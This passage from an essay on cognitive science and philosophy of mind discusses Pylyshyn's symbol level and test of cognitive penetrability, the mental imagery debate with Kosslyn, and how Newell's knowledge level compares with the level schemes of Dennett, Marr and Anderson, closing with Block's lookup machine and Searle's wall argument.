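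This answer makes the symbol level indispensable to Pylyshyn. In *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984), a chapter of his book, he agreed that different levels capture different generalizations, but he did not think psychologists could use whichever level was convenient. If nobody has even a sketchy idea of how a mechanism could produce a regularity, then stating the regularity only describes something that still needs explaining. For example, we might say that the witness dialled because he wanted help. If only an intelligent little man in his head could connect this wish to the movement of his finger, we would have explained nothing. Symbols allow a theorist to replace the little man with steps that need no intelligence.

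Pylyshyn added, citing Newell, that nobody had yet designed a complex information processor without a symbol level. This observation about the engineering of the time did not prove that such a processor was impossible. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) later treated the commitment to a symbol level as the main difference between their theory and neural-network models of the mind.

### Is meaning explained or only assumed?

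Encoding explains how a belief about an accident could have effects, but not why X17 is about an accident. Interpretations are easy to come up with. Campbell points out that we could invent a language in which Coke machines serve as names, and if anything we can interpret is a representation, then everything is one. In *How to think about mental content*, Egan considers a simple adding device. On the standard account, a state of the device carries information if and only if an interpretation assigns it a content. She also wants an account of how assigning content helps to explain the mind, "if indeed it does".

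The problem is more pressing for people than for MYCIN, because MYCIN's builders decided what its symbols would stand for and nobody did this for the witness's brain. If a psychologist supplies the interpretation, the content may belong only to her description, not to the witness. William Ramsey, in *Representation in classical computational theories*, argues that researchers' view of why representations matter comes largely from how they understand beliefs and other everyday notions. If so, computational theories cannot independently support those notions, because their idea of content comes from those same notions.

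Pylyshyn did not claim to have solved this problem. He called it one of the tougher problems in philosophy of mind and expected the eventual solution to include features of what computers do. In his defence, scientists often use an idea before anyone can explain it. Astronomers calculated the orbits of planets from gravity for two centuries without knowing how it could act across empty space. This is a good reason for psychologists to keep using the idea of content, but it is less help in deciding whether a particular machine has beliefs, because it gives no way to choose between rival interpretations of the machine's symbols.

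Another objection is that the theory contradicts itself. If physical states implement symbols and symbols implement the semantic level, the semantic level should reduce to the levels below it. But the argument from generalizations implies that it can't, because lower-level descriptions miss some generalizations. The contradiction disappears if we distinguish particular cases from whole classes. Every payment is a physical event, but no physical description fits all payments and nothing else. Similarly, each person's belief that somebody is hurt may be a physical state of that person, even if these states don't form a physical class. Newell's requirement that a level be defined in terms of the level below also applies to one machine at a time.

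A stronger version of the objection is that even a complete description of the witness's mental program would not determine what his symbols are about. Computation depends only on form, and Campbell's circuits show that one form can have two different contents. A defender of Pylyshyn can reply that the witness has eyes, ears and hands as well as a program. If seeing an accident regularly produces X17, and X17 regularly leads to calls for help, it would be perverse to interpret X17 as a binary number. This narrows the choice of interpretations considerably. But it also means that content depends partly on how a system is connected to its surroundings, so nobody could discover what the witness believes by examining his symbols alone.

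### Where Pylyshyn and Newell part

Newell and Pylyshyn both put their top levels immediately above the symbol level, explain action by an agent's knowledge and goals, and hold that physical symbols make this possible. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, compares Pylyshyn's scheme with the three levels of the vision scientist David Marr and finds this now common threefold division promising but misleading.

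Newell and Pylyshyn disagree about what has to be inside the agent. Newell's definition of knowledge refers only to what an observer can ascribe to the agent in order to predict its behaviour. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, reserved the word "representation" for what a system explicitly encodes. A planet, for example, moves according to the laws of physics but does not represent them in this sense, because it does not store them or look them up.

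Vision is a less obvious case. The image in the eye is flat, and an unlimited number of solid scenes could produce it. The visual system usually settles on one, usually the correct one, as though it assumed that light comes from above and that distance from the viewer varies gradually across most surfaces. Pylyshyn thought these assumptions were implicit in the system's structure rather than stored as statements, because the system considers only interpretations that fit them. He contrasted this with Sherlock Holmes, who explicitly uses his beliefs about the crime to examine each clue, so those beliefs count as representations.

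Newell's definition makes no such distinction. For Newell, an agent knows that light comes from above if ascribing that knowledge to it lets an observer predict what it will do. The robot with the wired bumper also knows about obstacles in Newell's sense, but by Pylyshyn's standard the wiring represents nothing.

Pylyshyn's standard is also stricter about detail. Suppose a linguist writes 40 rules of grammar and a colleague finds 30 rules that allow exactly the same sentences. The two sets are equally good if the rules only summarize what speakers say, but at most one set can be right if each rule corresponds to something inside the speaker. On the strictest reading, the symbols in each rule and their arrangement also correspond to something in the speaker, and only then did Pylyshyn call the rules explicitly encoded. He acknowledged that Noam Chomsky, the linguist whose realism about mental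 rules he admired, had not endorsed his distinction between explicit and implicit rules.

The difference also affects the conclusion Clara never drew, that the 8:10 will not run. Under Newell's rule of closure, she counts as knowing it. By Pylyshyn's standard, she represents only the three facts it follows from until some process in her head produces an expression for the conclusion.

Pylyshyn set a stricter standard because he wanted to know how people produce their behaviour, and he thought two theories could predict the same responses while only one was right about the process. He wrote that beliefs have the same status in cognitive science as atoms and molecules have in physics, which makes his claims about them riskier than Newell's. A neighbour who always predicts Clara's journeys correctly has described her knowledge well in Newell's sense, but he could still be wrong about what she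 represents in Pylyshyn's sense, because some of the regularity in her behaviour might come from the fixed structure of her mind. Pylyshyn proposed a way to tell which regularities depend on her beliefs without examining her brain: change the beliefs and see whether her behaviour changes in a way that makes sense given the new ones.

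## Pylyshyn's test for separating knowledge from fixed mechanism

If somebody tells Clara that the bus roof leaks, she may start taking a taxi on wet days. But if wine at lunch has slowed her reactions, nothing anybody tells her will restore them. A psychologist has to work out which of these cases a regularity in behaviour resembles before explaining it.

Pylyshyn used an imaginary box to show how easily an observer can get this wrong. Wires from the box carry electrical pulses, including single short pulses and pairs of short pulses. When a single pulse and a pair occur together, the pair comes first, except after the signal long, short, long, short, when the order reverses. An observer could confirm this for months and write a program that produces the same pattern. But an engineer who opened the box would find no circuit that holds back the single pulse.

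The box is sending English words in Morse code. A single short pulse stands for *e*, two short pulses stand for *i*, and long, short, long, short stands for *c*. The pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c", as in "field" and "receive". If the box sends German instead, the pattern disappears, even though its wiring is the same. The box would also break the pattern whenever it sent "weird" or "science", and only the spelling of those words explains these exceptions.

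The code itself stays the same when the text changes. A single short pulse stands for *e* in German as well as in English, so an engineer who wants to explain this regularity is right to look inside the box.

### Two ways to do a sum

Pylyshyn wanted to draw the same line in people. He called the fixed part the functional architecture, a term from computer science. It consists of the basic operations available to a system's programs, along with its fixed ways of storing and retrieving symbols. For example, the last digit of a calculator's answer may be off by one because of the size of its registers. That size is part of the functional architecture, so the error isn't a mistake in the program. Register size is also distinct from the calculator's materials, because machines with quite different parts can have registers of the same size.

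The architecture limits which programs a system can run directly. Some machines can fetch a stored item by name in one step, so a program can look up an entry in roughly the same number of steps however long the table is. A Turing machine has to move along its tape one cell at a time. According to *Constraining Functional Architecture*, the steps it needs for the same job grow with the square of the number of items, so ten times as many items take about a hundred times as many steps.

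A psychologist who writes a program to model someone's thinking assumes an architecture, whether or not she mentions it. If she can choose any basic operations she likes, her theory explains nothing, because she could account for a chess player's skill by giving the model a basic operation called "find the winning move".

Pylyshyn wanted a model to be *strongly equivalent* to the person it describes, meaning that both use the same algorithm, or step-by-step method. A model that only gives the same output for each input is *weakly equivalent*. A calculator that adds in binary is only weakly equivalent to a child who adds correctly, because the child uses a different method.

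Pylyshyn argued that psychologists can use behaviour to test for strong equivalence because they need not treat all behaviour alike. He was answering the psychologist John Anderson, who had argued in 1978 that behaviour cannot show which of two models is right if both predict the same behaviour. When a child does a sum, the model has to produce her answer. The time she takes, the order in which she looks at the digits, what she says as she works and the mistakes she makes are evidence of how she got the answer. If she answers 26 to 52 − 38, she has probably taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Researchers had built detailed models of subtraction from children's errors alone.

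### How the work grows

Pylyshyn proposed two tests of whether a model has the right basic operations. One compares how the amount of work changes as the input changes. Suppose a program adds by counting, so that for 4 + 3 it starts at 4 and counts three more. Another program adds column by column, using a stored table of sums of single digits. If we ignore carrying, they need the following numbers of steps:

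| Sum | Steps by counting | Steps by columns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 40 + 30 | 30 | 2 |
| 400 + 300 | 300 | 3 |

The two programs always give the same answers, but timing them on many sums distinguishes them. The time for a single sum isn't enough, because a fast machine that counts may beat a slow one that uses columns. If starting and finishing take a time *a* and each step takes *b*, the counting program needs *a* + *bn* to add the number *n*. The column program needs *a* + *bd*, where *d* is the number of digits, so its time hardly increases as the numbers get larger.

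Programs are *complexity equivalent* if their use of time, memory and other resources varies in the same way with every property of the input. A model may treat several steps as one basic operation if together they always use the same amount of resources, but it may not do this with a loop that repeats *n* times. An operation whose resource use depends on its input is therefore not basic, so the calculator that takes longer to find the logarithms of large numbers must be computing them in smaller steps. Pylyshyn considered complexity equivalence necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence.

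With people, psychologists usually rely on reaction times, as Sternberg did with his memorized letters, and assume that more steps take longer. This assumption can fail. In a computer, for example, a delay may depend on how far a disk drive's arm has to travel, which has nothing to do with the algorithm. A patient person could also imitate another system by working through its program by hand and pausing after each step to match its timing. Pylyshyn thought that steps of 20 to 100 milliseconds were probably basic operations, but he was more doubtful that slower ones were basic, such as forming a mental image, which can take over a second.

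### Changing the belief

Pylyshyn's other test looks for the influence of beliefs. A process is *cognitively penetrable* if it changes, in a way that makes logical sense, when the person's beliefs or goals change. Pylyshyn's listeners in Florence, for example, understood "they" in his sentence about the demonstrators differently because of what they knew about their city council. If he had told them that the sentence was about another city, they might have changed their minds, so working out what a pronoun refers to is not a basic operation. (Researchers apply a similar idea to language models when they implant a false fact and check whether a model reasons from it.)

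Pylyshyn had introduced the test in his 1980 article as the condition that basic operations must be cognitively impenetrable, meaning that beliefs and goals cannot affect them. The architecture is supposed to explain how beliefs and goals produce behaviour. If one of its operations depended on what a person believed, the theory would still have to explain that dependence. He argued that many models of the time did not meet this condition, because people's knowledge and goals affected the operations that the models treated as fixed.

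A process that fails the test is not basic, although some of its parts may be. For instance, people's expectations affect what they take an object to be, but seeing it begins with a fixed response to light.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. An experimenter who finds no change may have failed to change anyone's mind, since people often keep a belief after being told it is false, or may have chosen a belief that is irrelevant to the process. Even a process that no belief affects can consist of smaller steps. The calculator's logarithm routine doesn't depend on any beliefs, but its running times show that it isn't basic. Pylyshyn therefore recommended using both tests, and thought it an open question whether they would pick out the same operations.

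### Scanning an imagined map

Pylyshyn used the test mainly in a dispute about mental images. People who imagine a dog's nose and then its tail often feel that they are moving their attention across a picture. Stephen Kosslyn, an American psychologist, wanted to know whether moving attention farther across the image takes longer. In the best-known of the four experiments in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information* (1978), Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball asked 11 students to memorize a map of an imaginary island with seven locations, including a hut, a well and a lake. The students practised until they could draw every location within 0.64 centimetres of its correct position.

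On each trial, a student pictured the map, focused on one named object and then heard another word. If the word named something on the map, the student imagined a black speck flying straight to it, as fast as possible while still visible, and pressed a button when it arrived. If not, the student pressed a different button. The seven locations made 21 pairs, each a different distance apart. The average time rose nearly linearly with distance, with a correlation of 0.97.

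Another 11 students learned the same map and also began by focusing on one object, but they only had to decide, as quickly as possible, whether the second object was on the map. Their response times were almost unrelated to distance, with a correlation of 0.09. Kosslyn and his colleagues concluded that distance matters only when people use their images to answer, and that images preserve distances somewhat as pictures do. *The medium and the message in mental imagery* (Kosslyn, 1981) presented a theory in which images are temporary structures in an "analog spatial medium". If that is right, the medium is part of the mind's architecture, and scanning takes time because it crosses a distance in that medium.

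Pylyshyn thought the scanning times were more like the pulses from his box. Everyone knows that looking across a map takes longer than looking at the next object. If people understand "imagine scanning the map" as "imagine what it would be like to look across it", they will make longer scans take longer, and they can do this whatever form their images take. He called the knowledge they use tacit, because people may have it without being able to state it. He compared the experiment to asking someone to imagine a performance of the *Minute Waltz*, which requires them to make the imagined performance last about a minute.

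Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, describes two experiments, first reported in 1981, that tested this explanation by changing the task. In one, he and Liam Bannon used a real map with a light at each location. People switched the lights on and off, and whenever one came on, another went out. They then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next place lit up. The time between presses was unrelated to the distance between the places.

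In the other experiment, people memorized a map, focused on one place in their mental image of it and then heard the name of a second place. They had to give the compass direction from the second place back to the first. Pylyshyn argued that this required them to focus on the second place, but that how they shifted their focus there no longer seemed important to the task. The distance between the places again had no effect on how long they took to respond. Pylyshyn concluded in 1981 that mental scanning is cognitively penetrable, and that an explanation of it must refer at least partly to people's goals and tacit knowledge.

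### What the experiments settled

Kosslyn's own control group had already shown that different instructions can remove the effect of distance. He explained this by saying that these people had not needed their images. That explanation is less convincing for the experiment with lights, in which people said when they could see each place in their image, although an experimenter cannot check such reports.

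Pylyshyn's results are good evidence that people don't have to scan, but weaker evidence against a spatial medium. Someone standing in front of a real map can notice a light come on at the far side without tracing a path to it, even though the map has distances. The results do undermine the inference from scanning times to a spatial medium, because whether response times increase with distance depends on what people think the task requires.

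Another result from 1978 is awkward for Pylyshyn. Kosslyn and colleagues asked a different group to zoom in on the first object until it filled the image, then make sure they could "see" the second object before answering. The instructions didn't mention scanning or a flying speck, but response times still had a correlation of 0.89 with distance. Pylyshyn could reply that someone who imagines standing close to one object will naturally imagine looking across to the next. This is plausible, but it means tacit knowledge can explain an effect of distance whether or not the instructions mention scanning.

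Other researchers tested the explanation by asking people to predict the results of imagery experiments, and found that the predictions were often wrong. Pylyshyn objected that this tested people's amateur theories of psychology. He said the relevant knowledge is of how things look, which people may be unable to put into words. The distinction is reasonable, since most people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. But it leaves changes in behaviour as the main evidence for the knowledge, which makes the explanation hard to refute.

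In a reply to Pylyshyn's 2002 article, Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) argued that tacit knowledge is at best an incomplete explanation of imagery, and that it wasn't clear what theory he was proposing instead. They had a point. Pylyshyn defended what he called a null hypothesis, that thinking in images uses the same kind of representation as other thinking and differs only in its subject matter. But he wrote that he did not believe this "in my heart of hearts", and held only that nobody had yet satisfactorily explained how they differ. He also conceded that tacit knowledge might not explain every finding. For example, people who watch a moving object tend to remember it as having stopped further along than it did. In his view, part of this effect may come from the visual system, so even an effect that beliefs cannot change may reveal nothing about images.

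Kosslyn and his colleagues also argued that knowledge about the brain was crucial for settling the dispute. From the 1990s, his group reported that imagining an object activates parts of the visual cortex that are laid out like a map of what the eyes see. Pylyshyn's test cannot supply this kind of evidence, which doesn't depend on what people think the experimenter wants. Pylyshyn replied that even if the findings were correct, activity in such an area does not show that people think by examining a picture there. In *Is the "imagery debate" over?*, he wrote that he saw little reason to expect that researchers could use brain data to choose between psychological theories.

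In later experiments comparing imagined displays with visible ones, Borst and Kosslyn (2008) found that people scanned more slowly in imagination when they had to build the image from long-term memory, but that scanning rates in the two kinds of task were highly correlated. The tacit-knowledge account can explain this only if people also reproduce their own pace of looking. They may do so, but they would need to know more than that longer distances take longer to scan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*, most experts probably still accept some form of picture theory. If so, Pylyshyn's test weakened a famous argument for the theory without changing most experts' minds about it.

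### Stomach acid, half-effects and practice

Critics of the test pointed out that beliefs seem to affect almost everything in the body. If Clara learns that the tax office will audit her, her stomach may produce more acid, but nobody thinks digestion involves reasoning. Pylyshyn replied that the belief has no fixed connection with the acid. If Clara had kept perfect records, or thought the office was awarding prizes for the best-kept accounts, she would stay calm. She first infers from the news that she is in danger, and this state then has a regular physical effect. The test therefore counts her reasoning as penetrable, but not the chemistry of digestion, which responds only to chemicals.

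He treated indirect influence the same way. Suppose a robot can replace a faulty chip in its own circuits with one from a storage bin. Its program explains why it reaches into the bin, but the effect on its circuits depends on which chip is there. Similarly, someone who decides to take a drug changes her brain in a way that depends on the drug's chemistry, not on what she believes about it.

These replies work because the reasoning and the physical effect are easy to separate. Results are harder to interpret when new instructions reduce an effect without removing it. If the instructions halve the effect of distance on scanning times, for example, people may be scanning on some trials and jumping on others, or scanning may have one part that depends on beliefs and another that doesn't. Pylyshyn can say that penetrability comes in degrees only for the whole process, and that each part either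 responds to beliefs or does not. But experimenters see only the behaviour of the whole person, so without independent evidence of what the parts are, they can always divide the process differently to fit the result. Pylyshyn acknowledged this difficulty, and noted that it affects every attempt to test a theory of how people process information.

Slow changes in belief cause a similar problem. Pylyshyn pointed out that a scientist may take years to give up a belief that supports many others. In an hour-long experiment, such a belief would look the same as a fixed mechanism.

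Learning can also turn a regularity that depends on knowledge into one that depends on fixed mechanism. When Clara learns to type, she has to remember where each letter is. After ten years, she presses the keys without thinking about where they are. If she then borrows a French keyboard, on which A and Q are swapped, she can know about the swap and still press the wrong key. By Pylyshyn's test, a regularity that once depended on her knowledge now belongs at least partly to her architecture.

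Pylyshyn accepted that this could happen, and compared it to the way a computer can convert part of a program into a fast, fixed routine. He allowed that practice, growing up, illness and drugs could all change the architecture. He only ruled out the architecture changing in the way behaviour does when people learn new facts. "Fixed" therefore means unaffected by present beliefs, rather than innate or permanent.

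This keeps the test consistent but limits what it can show. Explaining why Clara's finger goes to that key requires mentioning a fact about keyboards that she once had to learn. Similarly, an engineer could wire "i before e except after c" into a box's circuits. If we sent the box German text, it would keep to the rule and misspell the German words, which would show that the rule was now part of the machinery but not that it came from English spelling.

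## Whether the levels are real or only ways of looking

An engineer who opens Pylyshyn's box, which emits pulses in Morse code, describes its wiring, and someone who knows the code describes the English words the pulses spell. Both can be right. They may be describing two levels that the box really has, or they may only be interested in different things. Newell held that levels exist in nature, whereas Dennett at first held that they depend on the person describing the system.

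Writers often equate Newell's and Pylyshyn's levels with Dennett's, David Marr's and John Anderson's. The schemes have a similar structure and differ most at the top level.

### Five sets of levels

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* uses the machine's physical state and the laws of physics, for example to predict that it will stop when a fuse blows. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes the machine works as its designer intended and works out its next move from the program. A human opponent usually can't do this, because the program is too complicated, so she takes the *intentional stance*. She assumes the machine knows the rules and wants to win, so she works out its best move and expects the machine to make it.

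Marr, a British vision scientist, wanted three kinds of explanation for any machine that processes information. His example, which McClamrock discusses, was a cash register. At the *computational* level, a theorist states what function the machine computes and why that function suits the task. Addition suits a cash register because a customer who buys nothing should pay nothing and the order of the goods should not change the bill. Multiplication would not work, because a single free item would reduce the whole bill to zero. At the *algorithmic* level, the theorist describes how the register represents numbers and what steps it follows, such as adding Arabic numerals from the right and carrying. At the *implementational* level, the theorist describes the parts, which may be metal wheels with ten notches or electronic circuits.

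Marr thought that research on vision had neglected the question of why. Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, quotes his remark about the "grandmother cell", an imaginary brain cell that responds only to the sight of one's grandmother. Marr's point was that finding the cell would prove that it exists but not explain why a brain should construct one.

Anderson, who had doubted that behaviour can show which of two models is right, later proposed a *rational* level, at which a psychologist predicts behaviour by working out what would be best for a person in a given environment. One of his main applications was memory. Suppose examining a memory takes C units of effort, finding the right one is worth G units, and p is the probability that this memory is the right one. A person should stop searching when pG < C. If G is 10 and C is 0.5, a memory is worth examining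 only if p is at least 0.05. This morning's news of a bus strike easily meets that condition, but news of a strike three years ago probably doesn't.

The usual comparison lines the schemes up like this:

| | Newell | Pylyshyn | Dennett | Marr | Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Knowledge level | Semantic level | Intentional stance | Computational level | Rational level |
| Middle | Symbol level | Symbol level | Design stance | Algorithmic level | Algorithm and implementation levels |
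| Bottom | Register-transfer level and those below it | Physical level | Physical stance | Implementational level | Biological level |

### Where the rows do not match

In the top row, Marr and Newell answer different questions. A theorist can say what function a cash register computes, and why addition suits a shop, without saying that the register knows or wants anything. Clara's neighbour says that she wants to stay dry and knows about the bus, but he hasn't stated a function from her inputs to her outputs and would find it very hard to do so. His description also has to change whenever she hears news, while the register computes the same function every day.

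Anderson's level is closer to Newell's, and Varma groups them together as theories on which thinking is rational. But Anderson's analysis is entirely about what is best, and Newell's principle has no notion of a best action. Newell also left forgetting to the symbol level, whereas Anderson can predict some of it at his top level because searching through memories takes effort.

The match in the middle row, between the symbol level and the design stance, is looser still. Someone can take the design stance towards an alarm clock that contains no symbols, and predict that it will ring at seven because its owner set it for seven. Newell matched his symbol level instead with what Dennett called the subpersonal stance, which Dennett illustrated with flow diagrams of AI programs.

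The bottom row combines levels that Newell had good reason to separate. A radio amplifier has a circuit-level description but no logic-level one, and calling both levels "physical" erases that distinction. Dennett's physical stance can also be taken toward anything, including a stone, so it does not pick out a class of systems.

Pylyshyn's top level comes closest to Newell's, although Pylyshyn required the system to encode what it believes.

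### Levels or kinds of question?

McClamrock argues that schemes like Marr's and Pylyshyn's conflate two changes in how we describe a system. In a change of grain, we break a part into smaller parts. In a change of context, we describe a part by what it does in its surroundings. An air valve in a carburettor is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. The valve is the same size either way, so calling it a throttle doesn't move us up a level. Similarly, a computer instruction that stores a number may set the carry digit of a sum at one point in a program and add a letter to a line of text at another.

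Both changes happen when Marr moves from a procedure with numerals to addition, or when Pylyshyn moves from symbols to what they are about. McClamrock thinks we should separate the two changes. How many levels of organization a machine has is then a fact about that machine. There may be many more than three, because a program may run on an interpreter written in a different language, which in turn runs as machine code. On this view, Marr found three kinds of question that we can ask at every level: how the parts work together, what they contribute to the whole system, and what implements them.

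This is a good objection to anyone who counts exactly three levels. It is weaker against Newell, who had more than three and allowed programmers to build one language inside another without leaving the symbol level. But it applies to his last step, from the symbol level to the knowledge level. He conceded that computer levels describe systems and not their surroundings. An aeroplane, for example, has no register-transfer description, although its onboard computer does. But an agent's knowledge is about its surroundings, so moving from Clara's symbols to her knowledge is partly a change of context, which none of the lower steps requires.

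That doesn't make her knowledge a matter of opinion, because a description can depend on a system's surroundings without depending on who gives it. For example, whether a valve is a throttle depends on where it is, but a mechanic who calls a throttle a choke is still wrong.

### Newell and Dennett on each other

Newell thought that he and Dennett were trying to characterize exactly the same class of systems, and that rationality had the same role in both theories. He also credited Dennett with an important step beyond Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century philosopher who had distinguished the mental from the physical by the fact that beliefs and desires are about things. In Newell's account, Brentano's distinction created an unbridgeable gap, because anyone who viewed a system as physical could no longer ascribe beliefs to it. Dennett kept the idea of systems with beliefs about the world but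 rejected the gap.

Newell complained that Dennett gave no technical analysis of intentional systems, did not work out how they reduce to programs, and left the levels "in the eye of the beholder". The last complaint is fair to the 1971 paper, where Dennett treated the choice of a stance as a practical decision and held that something is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to explain or predict its behaviour.

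Newell insisted that levels "really exist, as much as anything exists". Basden finds this claim at least three times in Newell's original paper and again ten years later, but no justification for it. He also notes that almost everyone who used the theory ignored the claim. Basden's criticism is too harsh for the lower levels. A radio amplifier, for example, has no logic level, however one looks at it.

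The criticism applies better to the knowledge level. Newell had said that real levels come with a technology for building systems to a specification. A programmer who uses Lisp automatically gets a symbol system, whatever the program is for. Nobody in 1980 had a comparable method that guaranteed a rational agent, and Newell admitted that his idea of one was "still mostly hope". So by his own standard, he had weaker evidence for the knowledge level than for the older ones.

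Kirsh (1983), in *Representation and Rationality*, offered a different defence. Critics had said that observers can interpret the same behaviour in different ways and that nothing determines which interpretation is right. He replied that knowledge can be as "robust" as anything in science. Philosophers of science usually call something robust if independent ways of finding out about it agree. An observer might compare what Clara says about the buses, where she goes on a dry morning and what she does after hearing the news. If all three suggest that she knows about the strike, her knowledge seems to be more than his invention. Kirsh did not think that such realism required sentences in her head, so he could agree with Newell without accepting Pylyshyn's internal code. However, he had doubts about deliberation, because any fact might be relevant to it.

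### Dennett's move towards realism

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Dennett that beings who could predict everything people do from physics alone would never need the intentional stance. Beliefs might therefore seem to be only a convenience for creatures who can't make such predictions. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Dennett replied that these beings would still fail to notice something real. His reply is close to Pylyshyn's argument about the witness at the telephone.

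Newell wrote a commentary on Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* in 1988, and Dennett reviewed Newell's *Unified Theories of Cognition* in 1993. Between those dates, Dennett moved some way towards Newell's position. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is only a point, but an engineer who ignores it may build a lorry that tips over. Dennett contrasted it with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. He gave the two points the same metaphysical status, but only centres of gravity are useful in science.

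His account of useful patterns relies on compression. Data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a complete list. Suppose Clara's neighbour has a weather diary and wants to record how she travelled on 250 working days. If she took the bus when it rained and cycled when it was dry, with seven exceptions, he can write down one rule and seven dates. If there were 120 exceptions, the rule wouldn't shorten his record. The number of exceptions depends on Clara, so he can't create the pattern by deciding to look for it.

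Dennett's main example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three of them are. These rules determine everything that happens on the grid. A certain shape of five cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict, without applying the rules, that after 400 steps the glider will be 100 squares further along the diagonal if nothing gets in its way. On a large enough grid, people could even build a chess computer from such shapes and predict its moves by asking what a good player would do. No single cell contains a belief about chess, and someone who looked only at single cells would not see that the computer was playing chess.

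Dennett and Pylyshyn still differ over cases where two observers find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions. One neighbour thinks Clara took a taxi in March because she forgot about the bus, and another thinks she wanted some comfort. Dennett accepted that there may be no further fact to decide between these descriptions. Pylyshyn thought there is such a fact, namely which beliefs and goals her symbols encode. Newell's view is less clear. He thought the knowledge level is real, but he defined knowledge by what an observer can ascribe to make predictions, and two ascriptions may predict equally well. He could be right that the level is real even if some questions about Clara's knowledge have no single answer.

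### A thermostat

Suppose a thermostat turns on a heater when the air is below 20 degrees. An observer can say that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, believes the room is too cold, and knows the heater will help. The principle of rationality then correctly predicts that the thermostat will turn the heater on. The principle also predicts mistakes. If somebody puts a warm hand over the sensor, the thermostat "believes" the room is warm and turns the heater off.

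Newell has to explain why this doesn't give nearly every device a knowledge level. He allowed that an agent could have finite knowledge, though it would be extraordinarily limited, and that an engineer can usefully describe even a simple component as an agent if its goals and surroundings are simple too. He could therefore accept the thermostat as a very limited agent. But then a mousetrap may be one too, and his hypothesis would exclude much less than it seemed to.

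Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance towards a thermostat. According to *Dennett's Ark*, a review in the London Review of Books, he justified this by saying that the stance works and that no other would work so well. That justification holds for a chess computer but not for a thermostat, because "the switch closes below 20 degrees" is just as short and predicts just as much. Dennett also pointed out that the same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. It has so few connections to the world that hardly anything makes its states about temperature. He thought that a thermostat and a person differ only in degree, and that richer connections narrow down what a system's states can be about.

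Pylyshyn's answer, that we lose nothing by leaving out a thermostat's beliefs, is the strongest. A functional description fits every heating thermostat, since they all turn on the heater when the temperature falls below the setting. No physical description fits them all, because they contain different materials, such as metal strips or electronic chips. Clara is different because she can learn about the strike in countless ways and use the news for any goal she has.

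### A machine that looks up every answer

In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation. Its builders store in it every possible conversation up to a certain length in which the machine's side is sensible. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and prints the next line. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence, even though its answers are as good as a person's.

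Nobody could build the table, because even if a questioner had only 1,000 possible remarks at each of ten turns, it would need replies for 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ different conversations. But a definition of knowledge should still give a sensible result for a machine that is merely impractical.

*The Mode of Computing* (Pineda, 2019) argues that looking things up is a real way of computing. To find the value of a function in Pineda's tables, a machine goes to the column for the input, finds the marked cell and reads the output from its row. With four inputs and seven possible outputs, there are (7 + 1)⁴ = 4,096 such functions, including those that give no output for some inputs, and the procedure is the same for all of them. In Block's machine, too, everything specific to buses or chess is in the table rather than the procedure.

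If we tell the machine that the buses are on strike and ask how to get to work, it recommends cycling. By Newell's definition, it has the same knowledge as a person who gives that answer for the same goal. Newell could reply that knowledge would need an infinite table, and that this machine has no answer to an eleventh question. That is a good reason to deny that it knows everything a person does, but it doesn't settle what the machine knows during the first ten turns. Newell held that knowledge corresponds to data together with the processes that use it. The machine has both, so he should accept that it has some knowledge.

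The later Dennett would find a real pattern in the replies, because the description "sensible answers about travel" is far shorter than the list of replies. He could add that the pattern comes from the intelligence of the builders, who worked out the replies. That seems right, but a pupil also gets much of what she knows from teachers, and we don't conclude that she knows nothing.

Pylyshyn has a better reason to deny that the machine has beliefs. Suppose the mail-order shop replaced its program with a list of totals for every price from 1 to 1,000. If postage rose from 3 to 4, the shop would have to change all 1,000 totals instead of one number in the program, because only the program has a part that stands for postage. Block's machine likewise has no part that encodes the strike and contributes to every reply that depends on it. This is the strongest answer, but someone would have to look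 inside the machine to establish it. Pylyshyn's usual tests aren't enough, because the machine's replies change sensibly when we give it new information, and its builders could store delays to imitate thinking time.

### A wall that runs a word processor

The American philosopher John Searle attacked the symbol level, on which both Newell and Pylyshyn relied. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he points out that a device has to produce a certain physical effect to be a thermostat or a carburettor, while a computer, on the textbook definition, only needs states that someone can label 0 and 1. He concludes that by this definition the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some of its molecules move in a pattern with the same structure as the program. If the wall is big enough, he adds, it is running every program, including any that a brain runs.

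The trick is easy to perform with the shop's program. Suppose that at three successive moments the wall's molecules are in states A, B and C. We label A "the price is 2", B "the postage is 3" and C "the total is 5", and the wall has gone through the steps of the sum. But if the price had been 4, the computer would have printed 7. The labels imply nothing about what the wall would have done. We also had to know the answer before we could write the last label. (The same freedom is a danger when researchers match algorithms to neural networks.)

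Searle grants most of this. He thinks a tighter definition of computation can probably exclude the wall, for example by requiring that a program's states have the right causal relations to each other and that people can program and control the mechanism. Newell already had such a requirement, since his levels have laws that predict behaviour. The later Dennett can say that the wall's labels are no shorter than the history they describe, so they reveal no pattern. Pylyshyn can say that the wall's labels don't qualify as symbols because their form doesn't cause the next step.

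Searle's deeper claim is that people assign symbols to physical things rather than discover them there. In his view, the fact that the same computation can run on different materials is only a consequence of this. A single logic gate gives his claim some support, because its physics doesn't determine whether a high voltage means 1 or 0. A gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high means 1, but it computes "or" if high means 0, because its output is then 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

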